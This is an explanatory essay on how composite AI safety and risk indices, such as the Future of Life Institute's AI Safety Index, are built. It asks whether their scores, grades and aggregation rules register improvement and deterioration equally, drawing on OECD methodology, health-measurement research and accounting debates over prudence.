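# Can Composite AI Risk Indices Register Improvement as Readily as Deterioration?

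## What AI risk indices are and how a score is built

AI risk indices are published scores that rate AI companies, AI models or governments on safety and risk. Nonprofits and university groups produce the best-known ones and usually update them, so readers can compare editions. Most are composite indices, which combine several indicators into a single score. An indicator is one measured or judged item, such as whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy.

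A prominent example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly those from AI. Twice a year, it has a panel of outside experts grade leading AI companies. In the Summer 2026 edition, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek received lower overall grades than in Winter 2025, while Meta received a higher one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud kept the same grades, and Mistral was included for the first time.

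Safety practices may well have worsened at the four companies whose grades fell, out of the eight with an earlier grade, but grades can also fall for other reasons. Reviewers may have grown stricter. The institute also added two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use, and xAI did not return the institute's survey this time, which left reviewers with less information. Four falls and one rise also don't show whether the panel would have noticed an improvement as large as the deterioration it recorded. That depends partly on how evidence is turned into a score.

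### From a concept to a number

The standard guide to building such scores is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The OECD, an organisation of democratic governments that compiles economic and social statistics, wrote it with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. On its page *Composite indicators*, the centre describes the handbook as a reference in the field. The handbook covers indices that compare and rank countries on matters such as competitiveness or innovation, but its steps also apply to companies. Several of the ten steps are statistical checks. The others are, in order, to define the concept, choose indicators, gather evidence, score it, put the scores on a common scale, weight them, aggregate them and publish the result.

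Suppose a research group wants to build an index that rates how well AI companies prepare for severe harm from their models. Stating that aim is the first step, and it is hard because people disagree about what good preparation consists of. In *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*, the European Commission warns that defining the concept and choosing the indicators may take up to two thirds of the project.

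The group chooses three indicators. The first is how many of 20 recommended elements appear in a company's safety framework, its published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks. The second is the share of harmful requests that the company's model fulfils in a test, and the third is an expert grade, from 0 to 4, for the company's whistleblowing policy. These indicators mix inputs with outputs, a weakness that the OECD finds too often in composite indices. In the OECD's example, an index that aims to measure innovation performance should not add research spending to the number of new products. A policy document is also an input, while a test result is closer to an output. The AI Safety Index has the same mixture, since one of its six domains includes test results for models and the others deal mainly with policies and practices.

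To gather evidence, the group reads company documents, runs the test, and hands the whistleblowing policies to coders, people who read evidence and assign scores. Two companies come out like this:

| Indicator | Company A, evidence | Company A, score | Company B, evidence | Company B, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework elements, out of 20 | 12 | 60 | 16 | 80 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 30% | 70 | 55% | 45 |
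| Whistleblowing policy, grade 0 to 4 | 2 | 50 | 1 | 25 |
| Simple average | | 60 | | 50 |

The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means better. A common way to get there is min-max normalisation:

score = 100 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

For the safety framework, the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 20, so 12 elements give a score of 60. Fulfilling more harmful requests is worse, so the group also reverses the test result by subtracting 30 from 100, which gives 70.

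The choice of endpoints affects the score. Many index makers take the minimum and maximum from the cases they are rating instead of from the scale itself. If the weakest company in the index had 8 elements and the strongest, company B, had 16, company A's 12 elements would score 50 instead of 60. If B then published all 20, A's score would drop to 33 even though A had changed nothing.

The group must also decide how to treat missing evidence. If company B had kept its whistleblowing policy secret, the group could have scored the silence as zero, for an average of 42, or left the indicator out, for an average of 62.5, and neither choice is neutral. The OECD separates data that are missing by chance from data that are missing because of the hidden value itself, as when households with high incomes are less willing to report them. No statistical test can detect the second kind. Data missing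 from AI companies plausibly belong to that kind, since a firm with a weak policy has a reason not to publish it, and the Future of Life Institute admits that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

Next, the group decides how much weight to give each indicator. With equal weights, company A leads by 60 to 50. If the group considers the safety framework more important and gives it 60% of the weight, with 20% for each of the other two indicators, A stays at 60 but B rises to 62 and takes the lead, even though neither company has changed. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", and this includes equal weights, which treat every indicator as equally important. Grouping the indicators also changes their weights. The Future of Life Institute averages six domain scores, so its four indicators on existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future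 AI) together count as much as its ten on information sharing.

An aggregation rule turns the indicator scores into one score. A simple average lets a strong result make up for a weak one, which the OECD calls compensability. The geometric mean, here the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, allows less compensation. It gives company A 59 and company B, whose results are lopsided, 45. A rule that takes the lowest score allows none, and gives A 50 and B 25. The right rule depends on whether a thorough policy document can make up for a model that fulfils more than half of the harmful requests it receives.

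An index's makers should test how much the scores depend on such choices before publishing them. The same evidence in the table has given company B scores from 25 to 62 and company A scores from 50 to 60. For this reason, the European Commission recommends publishing scores and ranks with confidence intervals. When the OECD wrote its guide in 2008, it found very few studies that considered this kind of uncertainty.

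Some statisticians would not combine indicators into a single score at all. Sharpe (2004), whom the OECD quotes, calls them "non-aggregators". They would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they find the weights arbitrary. "Aggregators" think a single score can capture something real and will attract the attention of the media and policy makers. The OECD takes neither side. It treats a composite index as a way to start a discussion, and says that building one depends more on craftsmanship than on agreed scientific rules. It builds composite indices of its own by the handbook's steps, but warns that users easily and often misinterpret them.

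### Five kinds of AI index

AI indices differ in what they rate, what evidence they use, and whether a higher score is better or worse. For expert-graded company scorecards such as the AI Safety Index, reviewers grade companies using public documents, test results and the companies' own answers to questions, and a higher mark is better. A narrower scorecard, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers only the published frameworks of twelve developers.

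Transparency checklists award points for what companies disclose. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's CRFM, a centre that studies large general-purpose models, scores developers on 100 indicators, using company reports and material that the team collects itself. A higher score is again better, but it means more openness, so a company could earn points for fully describing a risky practice.

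In a model risk monitor, a higher number usually means worse. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, introduced one in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. It covers models from 15 developers and uses benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, publishes another, the Risk Index, which draws on six tests for high-risk behaviours, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

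Incident counts add up reported harms and failures, so a higher number looks worse, although the count also rises when more people file reports. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey of the field by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, finds that documented reports of AI incidents are increasing. Symbolic clocks also give the public a single running figure for danger. Their keepers weigh recent events and express a judgement as minutes to midnight, so a smaller number is worse.

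Indices of government policy count laws, strategies and public bodies, or score them country by country from official texts. Stanford HAI gives policy and governance a chapter in the same report. A higher number normally means more government activity. That is not necessarily an improvement, because a country can pass a law and never enforce it, but readers tend to take it as one.

A rise therefore indicates improvement on a scorecard but deterioration on a risk monitor, so readers cannot interpret a headline about a "record high" without knowing which kind of index it refers to.

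### Levels, changes and ranks

An index gives readers three different facts about each case. The level is where the case stands on the scale at one date, the change is the difference between its levels at two dates, and the rank is its position among the cases in the index.

A score's level measures distance from a standard. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the median company scores 18%, and an imaginary company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%. Even without a second edition, these figures show that companies could score much higher by copying one another.

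Ranks are the easiest to read but give the least information. The OECD observes that ranking lets users follow relative positions over time but discards the levels. Alibaba Cloud's score in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* fell from 0.98 in 2025 to 0.87 in the summer of 2026, on a scale where an F is worth 0 and an A is worth 4, yet it climbed from eighth place to sixth because xAI and DeepSeek fell further. The institute put the heading "Meta improves and xAI deteriorates" above a sentence that gives only places, sixth to fourth for Meta and fourth to seventh for xAI. Their scores happened to move in the same directions, with Meta going from 1.10 to 1.32 and xAI from 1.17 to 0.65, but judging by rank alone would also have credited Alibaba Cloud with an improvement.

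Letter grades and the scores behind them can show different changes within the same edition. Four of the eight companies received a lower grade, but seven received a lower score, Anthropic by only 0.01. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28, which moved it from C+ to C because a C+ starts at 2.3. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, more than twice as much, but it kept its C.

Measuring change also demands more of an index than measuring a level, because both editions must measure the same thing in the same way. Many composite indices were designed for other purposes. The OECD wrote its handbook for indices that compare and rank countries, and listed the time dimension among the subjects that future versions should treat more fully. It advises that there are grounds for keeping weights fixed when the aim is to follow a set of variables through time, but that weights should change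 when the aim is to define best practice or set priorities. An index that keeps up with current priorities may therefore be useful each year but make a poor time series. The Future of Life Institute wants its index to reflect current priorities and also show change over time. It carried 35 of its 37 indicators over from the previous edition, and says that this stability makes "both genuine progress and persistent gaps visible".

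Journalists seem drawn to changes in scores, and so are the index makers. In its release *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, the Future of Life Institute described scores in one domain as "considerably down" on previous editions. The Stanford team reported its 2025 results with the words "Companies score worse this year". The mean score had fallen 17 points, which coincided with the team's first revision of the indicators.

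In a small sample of three headlines about the Summer 2026 index, two announce a deterioration. These are Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The third, from an AFP story in Digital Journal, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), describes the current level of safety. The deterioration in the two headlines is in company commitments rather than scores. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Of those four companies, only OpenAI received a lower overall grade. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept theirs, and Meta's went up.

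## What equal sensitivity to improvement and deterioration means

An index is equally sensitive in both directions if an improvement moves the score as far, as reliably and as soon as a deterioration of the same size. Otherwise, the index has a directional asymmetry, and its responsiveness (how far and how reliably the score follows a real change) depends on the direction of the change.

Equal sensitivity can be defined precisely by comparing two companies that start with identical safety practices and scores. The true quality of one company's practices then rises by an amount d, and the other's falls by d. An observer can compare how far the two scores move on average, how likely the index makers are to report each change, and how many editions pass before they do.

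Suppose that the improvement moves the score by +2 points on average and the deterioration moves it by −6. Tests vary and reviewers disagree, so a measured change also contains noise, which here follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The makers report only changes of more than 3 points. With Z as a standard normal variable, the chances of a correct report are:

improvement: P(Z > (3 − 2) / 3) = P(Z > 0.33) ≈ 37%

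deterioration: P(Z < (−3 + 6) / 3) = P(Z < 1) ≈ 84%

In another 5% of cases, noise leads the makers to report the improvement as a deterioration. They make the opposite mistake in about one in 740 deteriorations. A more cautious reporting rule widens the gap. If the makers report only changes of more than 6 points, they catch 9% of the improvements and 50% of the deteriorations.

The same probabilities determine the average delay before the index correctly reports a change. If both companies keep changing by d from one edition to the next, and the noise is independent each time, the first correct report takes an average of 2.7 editions for the improving company and 1.2 for the deteriorating one. If the index is published twice a year, these delays are about 16 months and 7 months.

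Such an asymmetry can also make the score a misleading measure of a company's current practices. A company that gets worse by d and then fully recovers loses 6 points and regains 2, so it ends 4 points below a rival that has the same practices but never got worse. The asymmetry of a scale with uneven steps doesn't have this effect. A step down from 50 may lower the score by more than a step up from 50 raises it, but a company that returns to its earlier practices regains all the points it lost.

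### Why counting rises and falls is not enough

Several other things can look like a directional asymmetry. A constant bias in level is the easiest to rule out. If reviewers score every company 10 points too low in every edition, the error disappears when we subtract one edition's score from the next.

Random noise hides changes in both directions equally. If an index's score moves by +4 for an improvement and −4 for a deterioration, with the same noise and reporting rule as before, its makers correctly report 63% of each. If the noise doubles, they correctly report 57% of each and report 12% in the wrong direction, up from 1%.

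A trend in reviewers' standards is harder to recognise. Suppose the same index's reviewers become stricter and score every company 2 points lower than they would have in the previous edition. The improvement now moves the score by +2 and the deterioration by −6, as in the first example, even though the index responds equally to both. The two cases differ only in the scores of companies that have not changed, which fall by 2 points on average under stricter reviewers but stay the same under a pure directional asymmetry.

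The world may also simply have got worse. The table compares these explanations for an imaginary index of 100 companies, with noise and the reporting threshold both set at 3 points throughout.

| Explanation | Average score change if a company improves / stays the same / deteriorates | What really happened | Reported rises and falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal responsiveness, no trend | +4 / 0 / −4 | 50 improved, 50 deteriorated | 32 and 32 |
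| Directional asymmetry | +2 / 0 / −6 | 50 improved, 50 deteriorated | 19 and 44 |
| Stricter coders | +2 / −2 / −6 | 50 improved, 50 deteriorated | 19 and 44 |
| True downward trend | +4 / 0 / −4 | 28 improved, 3 stayed the same, 69 deteriorated | 19 and 44 |

A reader who sees only 19 rises and 44 falls can't tell the last three rows apart. The sizes of the changes don't distinguish them either, since small rises may come from a sluggish score or from companies that improved only a little. With few companies, chance could also explain the imbalance. The four lower grades and one higher grade in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index would fit even the first row, because if rises and falls are equally likely, five changes include at least four falls about 19% of the time.

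To separate the explanations, someone needs evidence from outside the index about which companies really changed, and by how much.

### Responsiveness in health measurement

Health researchers have long looked for such evidence, because a questionnaire that misses real changes in patients is of little use for judging a treatment. They usually compare the questionnaire with an "anchor", a separate judgement of whether the patient got better or worse. They also divide the average change in score by a standard deviation. The effect size uses the standard deviation of the starting scores, and the standardised response mean uses that of the changes. In the example above, the standardised response mean, ignoring its sign, is 0.67 for an improvement and 2 for a deterioration.

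A good result on these measures may reflect change in only one direction. *Responsiveness of EORTC QLQ-C30, QLQ-CR38 and FACT-C quality of life questionnaires* reports a standardised response mean of 0.64 for physical function in colorectal cancer patients who felt better during chemotherapy. That figure is based on only 17 patients. Only 5 felt worse, so the researchers did not calculate responsiveness to deterioration.

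For *Meaningful change in cancer-specific quality of life scores*, Cella, Hahn and Dineen (2002) gave 308 cancer patients a quality-of-life questionnaire and asked them two months later whether they were sizably worse, minimally worse, the same, minimally better or sizably better. Patients who said they were worse had considerably larger score changes than patients who reported a comparable improvement. Part of the difference came from patients who began near the top of the scale and had little room to rise, but a difference remained after the researchers excluded those patients.

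The questionnaire seems to respond more to deterioration, but Cella and colleagues suggest that patients tend to play down bad news about their own condition. A patient who reports being "minimally worse" may then have lost more than one who reports being "minimally better" has gained, so the larger change in score may be accurate. The patients' ratings, which served as the anchor, were also only weakly correlated with the changes in their scores (0.07 to 0.35). Directional asymmetry is defined for changes of equal size, and these ratings don't guarantee that the changes were equal.

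The minimal clinically important difference is the smallest change in a score that matters to patients. Early guidelines for a widely used cancer questionnaire, the QLQ-C30, set it at 10 points for every scale, but later estimates often differ between improvement and deterioration. Hong, Bosco and colleagues (2013), in *Patient self-appraisal of change and minimal clinically important difference*, studied 627 patients before and during cancer treatment. They advised clinicians to pay attention when a score drops by at least 6 points or rises by at least 3. Among transplant patients who reported an improvement, they found a meaningful threshold for only one scale, overall quality of life.

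Sometimes improvement may need a larger change than deterioration to count as important. *Minimal Clinically Important Differences in the Cancer Quality of Life Questionnaires* covers 222 people with head and neck cancer and uses a standard rating of how well a patient manages daily life as its anchor. The thresholds on the same questionnaire ranged from 7.2 to 16.7 points for deterioration and from 10.0 to 16.7 for improvement. The comparison between the two lowest figures is imperfect because they belong to different scales, but it doesn't suggest that deterioration needs the larger change.

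The closest parallel for a composite score is *Psychometric validation of the EORTC QLQ-HCC18*, a study of a questionnaire for liver cancer. The questionnaire's overall index separated patients who had improved from those who had stayed the same, but not patients who had deteriorated from those who had stayed the same. This doesn't prove that the index registers improvement better than deterioration, because one result can be significant and the other non-significant without the two differing significantly from each other. The effects were also small, and each group compared had only about 50 to 60 patients.

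Patients' standards can shift too. In *Minimal important differences and response shift in health-related quality of life*, a study of people with multiple myeloma, patients rated their fatigue at two visits, and at the second they also re-rated how tired they had been at the first. Measured from the original ratings, fatigue fell by 13.5 points among those who improved and rose by 7.7 among those who deteriorated. Measured from the re-ratings, it fell by 13.9 and rose by 20.5, so which direction shows the larger change depends on the starting point researchers use. Patients who got worse re-rated their earlier fatigue almost 13 points lower, while those who got better hardly changed their rating. A shift in standards can therefore differ between improving and deteriorating cases, unlike the uniform shift the table above assumes for stricter coders, and is then much harder to separate from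 a directional asymmetry.

Timing causes a similar difficulty. *Score interpretation thresholds*, a paper on thyroid cancer, estimates the deterioration threshold over the six weeks after the first questionnaire and the improvement threshold over the following six months. Any difference between the two could come from the longer interval as well as from the direction of change.

### The case for deliberate asymmetry

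Some people would want a risk index to react more strongly to bad news than to good news. If an index misses a real danger, the harm may be severe and permanent, while a false alarm may cause a company some embarrassment and take up some of a regulator's time. One broken promise can also immediately reveal a lot about whether to trust a company, whereas keeping a promise proves little until it goes against the company's interests.

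The usual reply is that this caution belongs in the decision rule, meaning the rule by which someone acts on the score, and that the measurement should stay neutral. Decision theory has a simple formula for the purpose. If p is the probability that a company has become more dangerous, M is the cost of missing it and F is the cost of a false alarm, then acting is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a regulator should act once p exceeds 10%. An investor for whom that ratio is different can use the same p with a different threshold.

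A regulator can be as cautious with a neutral score as with a biased one. Using the index that moves by +4 and −4, again with a noise of 3 points, a cautious regulator might investigate any fall of more than 1 point and credit only rises of more than 5. This regulator would catch 84% of the deteriorations and credit 37% of the improvements, exactly as in the asymmetric example. The regulator can also see the drawback, which is that 37% of the companies that haven't changed will be investigated. If the makers build the caution into the score instead, users can't remove it unless they know how large it is.

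Accountants have argued over the same question for years. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose financial reporting rules are used in many countries, dropped the word "prudence" from its general principles in 2010 in favour of neutrality. According to Accountancy Age's *FRC urges IASB to reintroduce concept of prudence* (2014), the UK's Financial Reporting Council wanted prudence restored, so that companies would report all losses promptly but recognise gains only with "adequate evidence".

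The IFRS Foundation's *Prudence*, a staff paper for the board, distinguishes two kinds of prudence. Cautious prudence is care under uncertainty, applied equally to gains and losses. Asymmetric prudence means recognising losses systematically earlier than gains. The board chose cautious prudence. Its 2018 text, quoted in Disclosure Hub's *The IASB’s conceptual framework* (2018), states that prudence "does not imply a need for asymmetry" and that understating income now can lead to overstating it later. Similarly, if reviewers of an AI index withhold credit for an improvement until they feel sure of it, the score eventually rises in an edition when nothing improved.

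IFAC (2015), the International Federation of Accountants, criticized the board's solution, writing that the board was "defining away a conflict" between prudence and neutrality. IPE, a news service for pension investors, quoted an Oxford professor's objection that prudence in this sense "adds nothing to the concept of neutrality". Both critics accept that asymmetric caution differs from neutral measurement, and the reply depends only on that distinction.

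However, neutrality is harder to achieve than the reply suggests. Another staff paper, the IFRS Foundation's *Asymmetry in treating gains and losses*, recommends making clear that neutral reporting can set different requirements for recognising income and expenses. An AI index might need unequal rules for a similar reason. Companies like to announce improvements and have reason to hide failures, so a company's claim to have improved is weaker evidence than its admission of a failure. Reviewers who gave both the same weight would make the score too responsive to improvement. Asymmetry can also arise without anyone intending it. Barker (2015), in *Conservatism, prudence and the IASB's conceptual framework*, argues that a neutral application of the board's own definitions already puts a company's book value below its economic value.

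Concerns about incentives are also hard to move from the score into a decision rule, because a published grade affects companies before any regulator uses it. If a company could regain its full score by restoring a dropped promise a year later, it would have less reason to keep the promise in the meantime. But if it can never regain lost points, it has less reason to improve. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. Index makers who want to deter broken promises could announce a separate penalty instead of adjusting the score.

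### A safety pledge withdrawn and restored

A withdrawn pledge is a difficult case for this reply because trust seems to be part of what the index should measure. Anthropic originally committed in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

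On the size of the deterioration, Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and that an escape clause had always made the pledge conditional. They had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. They still consider the change a reason for concern, because the pledge had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and because some people lost trust in its other commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi gives the company some credit for openness and considers it better to break a commitment officially than silently later.

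Anthropic has since moved partly in the other direction. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). But its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), in force from July, still states that the company cannot commit unilaterally to the measures it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 30 November the chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay could last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". The delay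 is cautious, but it doesn't bind the company when it trains the model after this one.

An indicator for the text of the pledge would therefore have fallen in February and stayed down. An indicator for safeguards in place would not have moved in February, and one for conduct might have risen in November. The Future of Life Institute, whose Summer 2026 edition used evidence up to 3 June, asks Anthropic to reverse its retreat from the pause commitment and to "restore credibility of commitments". The company could reverse the retreat in a day by changing a document, but restoring credibility would take longer.

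Suppose Anthropic restored the old pledge word for word. The indicator for the text should then return to its old value, but a measure of credibility might not. Say an index is meant to measure the chance that the company would actually pause when its policy required it. Experts might put this chance at 60% under the original pledge, 20% without it and 35% under the restored one, because they have now seen the company drop it once. The score would fall by 40 points and regain only 15. If the estimates are right, this is not a directional asymmetry, because the restoration changed the chance of a pause less than the withdrawal did.

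The original 60% estimate could be wrong, though. Perhaps the company was never likely to pause, and the withdrawal only revealed this. If so, the makers should correct the earlier edition to 35%, and the series would then run 35, 20, 35, with equal movements down and up. If they left the old score unchanged, they would record the correction of their own error as a deterioration in the company.

Reviewers must also decide what counts as evidence. They might lower a score as soon as a company announces that it is dropping a pledge, but raise it only after the company has kept the restored pledge for a year. The IASB rejected this practice for company accounts when it wrote that prudence doesn't imply "a systematic need for more persuasive evidence" for gains than for losses. To treat gains and losses alike, reviewers could either count announcements as evidence, with a wide margin of uncertainty,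 or wait for conduct. If they had waited for conduct, they would have found little deterioration in February, when the existing safeguards stayed in place.

The reply therefore holds for the text and for conduct, but an index meant to measure trust can't leave trust out. Someone has to choose between 35% and, say, 25%, and a cautious reviewer may choose the lower figure to be safe without recording that choice. The index's makers could guard against this by stating in advance what a company would have to do, and for how long, to get back to 60%. If no conduct could achieve that, the credibility indicator can only fall or stay where it is.

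## Scales and aggregation rules that favour one direction

A credibility score that no conduct can restore is an extreme case, but many ordinary scales and formulas also respond differently to a rise than to a fall, even when the coders are honest and the evidence is perfect.

Take an index with two indicators that both stand at 50 out of 100, and let one of them move by 10 points. The simple average, or arithmetic mean, goes to 55 or 45, a change of 5 either way. The geometric mean, here the square root of the product, gives:

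rise: √(60 × 50) ≈ 54.77, a gain of 4.77

fall: √(40 × 50) ≈ 44.72, a loss of 5.28

If an index takes the lower of two indicators as its score and both stand at 50, a 10-point rise in one leaves the score at 50 because the other has not moved, while a 10-point fall in one lowers the score to 40.

### Where the unevenness comes from

The geometric mean works with ratios instead of differences. Going from 50 to 60 multiplies an indicator by 1.2, but going from 50 to 40 divides it by 1.25, a larger ratio. A fall to 41.7 would divide it by 1.2, and the geometric mean would then change by the same factor, about 1.095, in both directions. The geometric mean therefore treats improvement and deterioration equally if equal ratios count as equal changes. That may be reasonable for the time an attacker needs to break a safeguard, where going from one hour to two could matter as much as going from ten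 to twenty. It is less reasonable for points on a checklist.

The gap between gains and losses widens at low scores. If both indicators start at 20, raising one by 10 adds 4.49 to the score, while lowering it by 10 removes 5.86. If either indicator reaches zero, the score is zero regardless of the other.

The best-known index of this type is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) calculates for countries as the geometric mean of scores for health, education and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) use the example of Benin, whose scores of 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income give an index of 0.515. Raising Benin's education score by 0.1 would increase the index by 0.040, while lowering it by 0.1 would reduce the index by 0.048. An arithmetic mean would change by 0.033 in either case.

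All these rules belong to one family, the power means. For two indicators x and y, the formula is:

M = ((xᵖ + yᵖ) / 2)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Mariani (2024) notes that negative values of p penalise imbalance between indicators and emphasise improvements in the low ones. In the example, p = −1 gives a gain of 4.55 and a loss of 5.56. Values above 1 make the gain larger than the loss. With p = 2, the score gains 5.23 and loses 4.72, and at plus infinity it becomes the maximum, which gains 10 and loses nothing. An index maker can therefore favour either direction by choosing p, without changing the evidence.

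When indicators are tied, as they are in the example, the minimum falls more readily than it rises, but it treats both directions alike when one indicator is well below the rest. If two indicators stand at 50 and 70, a 10-point move in the lower one changes the score by 10 points in either direction, and a 10-point move in the higher one leaves it unchanged. Now suppose an index covers six areas, all at 50, and each is equally likely to rise or fall by 10, independently of the others. The minimum rises only if all six rise, which has a 1 in 64 chance, and otherwise falls. The arithmetic mean would on average stay at 50.

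All these formulas use only the current values of the indicators, so a company that slips and then recovers regains its old score.

### When an uneven rule is the right one

An index is equally sensitive to improvement and deterioration if it responds equally to changes of equal size in what it measures. A 10-point rise and a 10-point fall in one indicator don't always represent changes of equal size. Suppose two indicators score how well a company protects its computer network and its buildings against someone trying to steal a model, and both scores are 50. The thief needs only one way in, so raising building security to 60 leaves the model about as easy to steal as before, whereas a fall to 40 makes theft easier.

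The minimum is correct here, changing by 0 in the first case and −10 in the second. The arithmetic mean is wrong in both, rising by 5 for an improvement that hardly helped and falling by only 5 for a deterioration that had its full effect. A minimum therefore suits a system that fails at its weakest part. But if, for example, a whistleblowing policy and a published safety framework each reduce risk on their own, a minimum would hide a real improvement in either.

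A more moderate justification for the geometric mean is that strength in one area shouldn't cancel weakness in another. Mazziotta and Pareto (2022) call components non-substitutable when an index allows no compensation between them. In their example, a high national income can't offset a low life expectancy. The geometric mean only partly meets that strict standard, because a higher income still raises the Human Development Index when life expectancy stays low. UNDP allows full compensation within education, where it takes the arithmetic mean of the schooling adults have had and the schooling children can expect, because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get all their children into school.

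A geometric mean can also make improvement in a weak area more visible than an arithmetic mean does. If a company scores 20 and 80, raising the weaker score by 10 adds 8.99 points to the geometric mean, while raising the stronger one by 10 adds 2.43. The arithmetic mean rises by 5 in both cases. The geometric mean still reacts more to deterioration, since a 10-point fall in the weaker score would lower it by 11.72 points. The OECD concludes that a geometric index gives countries a greater incentive to work on their weak areas, although countries with low scores prefer an arithmetic one.

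### Rules that depend on the past

The running maximum is the highest value so far in a series. If x is the newest score and R the reported figure, the rule at edition t is:

Rₜ = max(Rₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Concordia AI's risk monitor reports a running maximum, so its figures can't fall when a safer model is released. Suppose a developer releases three models in turn, with risk scores of 40, 60 and 45, where higher is worse. The reported figures would be 40, 60 and 60. The third model is much safer than the second, but the series shows no change, and it would stay at 60 even if a fourth model scored 5.

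Measurement error makes such a record rise even when the true risk is constant. If ten successive models all have a true risk of 50, and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 3, the record will average 54.6 by the tenth model. Later measurements cannot correct this error, because they cannot lower the record.

One alternative is the maximum over the models currently in use:

Cₜ = max of the current scores of all models in use at time t

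If the developer withdraws the model that scores 60, this figure falls to 45. If the developer keeps the model in use but improves its safeguards enough to lower its score to 50, the figure falls to 50. If the model stays in use unchanged, the figure stays at 60, as it should, because people are still exposed to it. When models are tied, this rule also registers deterioration more readily than improvement, though the bias is milder. If two models score 50 and one worsens by 10 points, the figure rises to 60, but if one improves by 10 points, the figure stays at 50. This mirrors the behaviour of the minimum, and it is correct if the aim is to report the worst risk that users face.

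A running maximum is sound as a historical record if it is clearly labelled as one. It can also describe present risk when nobody can withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can keep copies and run them after the developer moves to a safer model. Even then, the risk may fall if other defences improve, and the index makers would have to rescore the old model to show the change.

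On a scale where higher means safer, a running maximum can register improvement but not deterioration. A company whose safety practices scored 40, then 60, then 45 would keep the score of 60.

The OECD lists yearly percentage changes among the ways to put indicators on a common scale. This rule also depends on the past and favours improvement, though less obviously. If a company's indicator goes from 50 to 60, it rises by 20%, but when it returns to 50 it falls by only 16.7%. Averaging the two changes gives growth of 1.7% a year, although the company has ended up where it started.

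### Ceilings, floors and coarse grades

A scale that stops at 100 has a ceiling effect because it can't show improvement beyond that point. When both indicators from the first example are at 95 and real quality in one area improves by the equivalent of 10 points, its indicator can gain only 5, so the arithmetic mean rises by 2.5. A deterioration of the same size lowers the mean by 5. Near the bottom of the scale, a floor effect reverses this. When both indicators are at 5, the same improvement raises the mean by 5, but the same deterioration lowers it by only 2.5.

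In the Human Development Index, UNDP deliberately gives no direct credit for income above $75,000 per person. Nine countries, including Norway, Qatar and Singapore, were above that limit in 2023. A country at $80,000 would keep the same income score if it gained $10,000 per person, but its score would fall slightly if it lost $10,000.

Below the limit, UNDP uses the logarithm of income because each extra dollar probably adds less to what people can do. For a country at $20,000 per person, a gain of $10,000 adds 0.061 to the income score, while a loss of $10,000 subtracts 0.105. If UNDP is right about the value of extra income, this asymmetry is accurate, just as taking the minimum is accurate for a chain of defences.

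AI scorecards are more likely to reach the bottom of their scale. The median company scored 18% in the 2025 evaluation of published safety frameworks, so it could rise by 82 points but fall by only 18. Whether this distorts the results depends on what zero means. If zero means that a company's framework has none of the recommended elements, there is nothing left to remove and the scale loses no information. But if zero covers both doing nothing and hiding dangerous test results, a company can get worse without its score falling.

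A yes/no indicator has only two values, so at any time it can move in only one direction. On a checklist of 20 such elements, a company with 16 can lose 16 points but gain only 4. If every element were equally likely to change, whether or not the company had it, this company's score would tend to fall, and the score of a company with 4 elements would tend to rise. A checklist on which most companies score low would therefore tend to show improvement. Yes/no indicators also don't measure degree. If an indicator records only whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy, the score stays the same when the company expands a one-page policy into a thorough procedure, or does the reverse.

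Letter grades create the same problem with wider steps. On a common American school scale, an F covers everything below 60, while a D covers the 60s and a C the 70s. A company that climbs from 10 to 50 still has an F, while one that slips from 61 to 59 drops from D to F. A fall from 50 to 10 doesn't change the grade either, but a company that already has an F can change its grade only by improving, and most such companies would have to improve a lot. Near a boundary, a trivial change can look important, as when OpenAI lost a grade in the AI Safety Index after its score fell by 0.03.

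The way category boundaries are set also affects whether an index registers improvement. Some index makers set them by percentile, giving 100 points to the top 5% of cases, 80 to the next 10%, and so on. The OECD warns that such categories make it difficult to follow increases over time and force cases into different bands even when their scores hardly differ. UNDP has used the same boundaries for its categories since 2014, so any number of countries can move up. A country enters the top category when it reaches 0.800, regardless of how other countries score.

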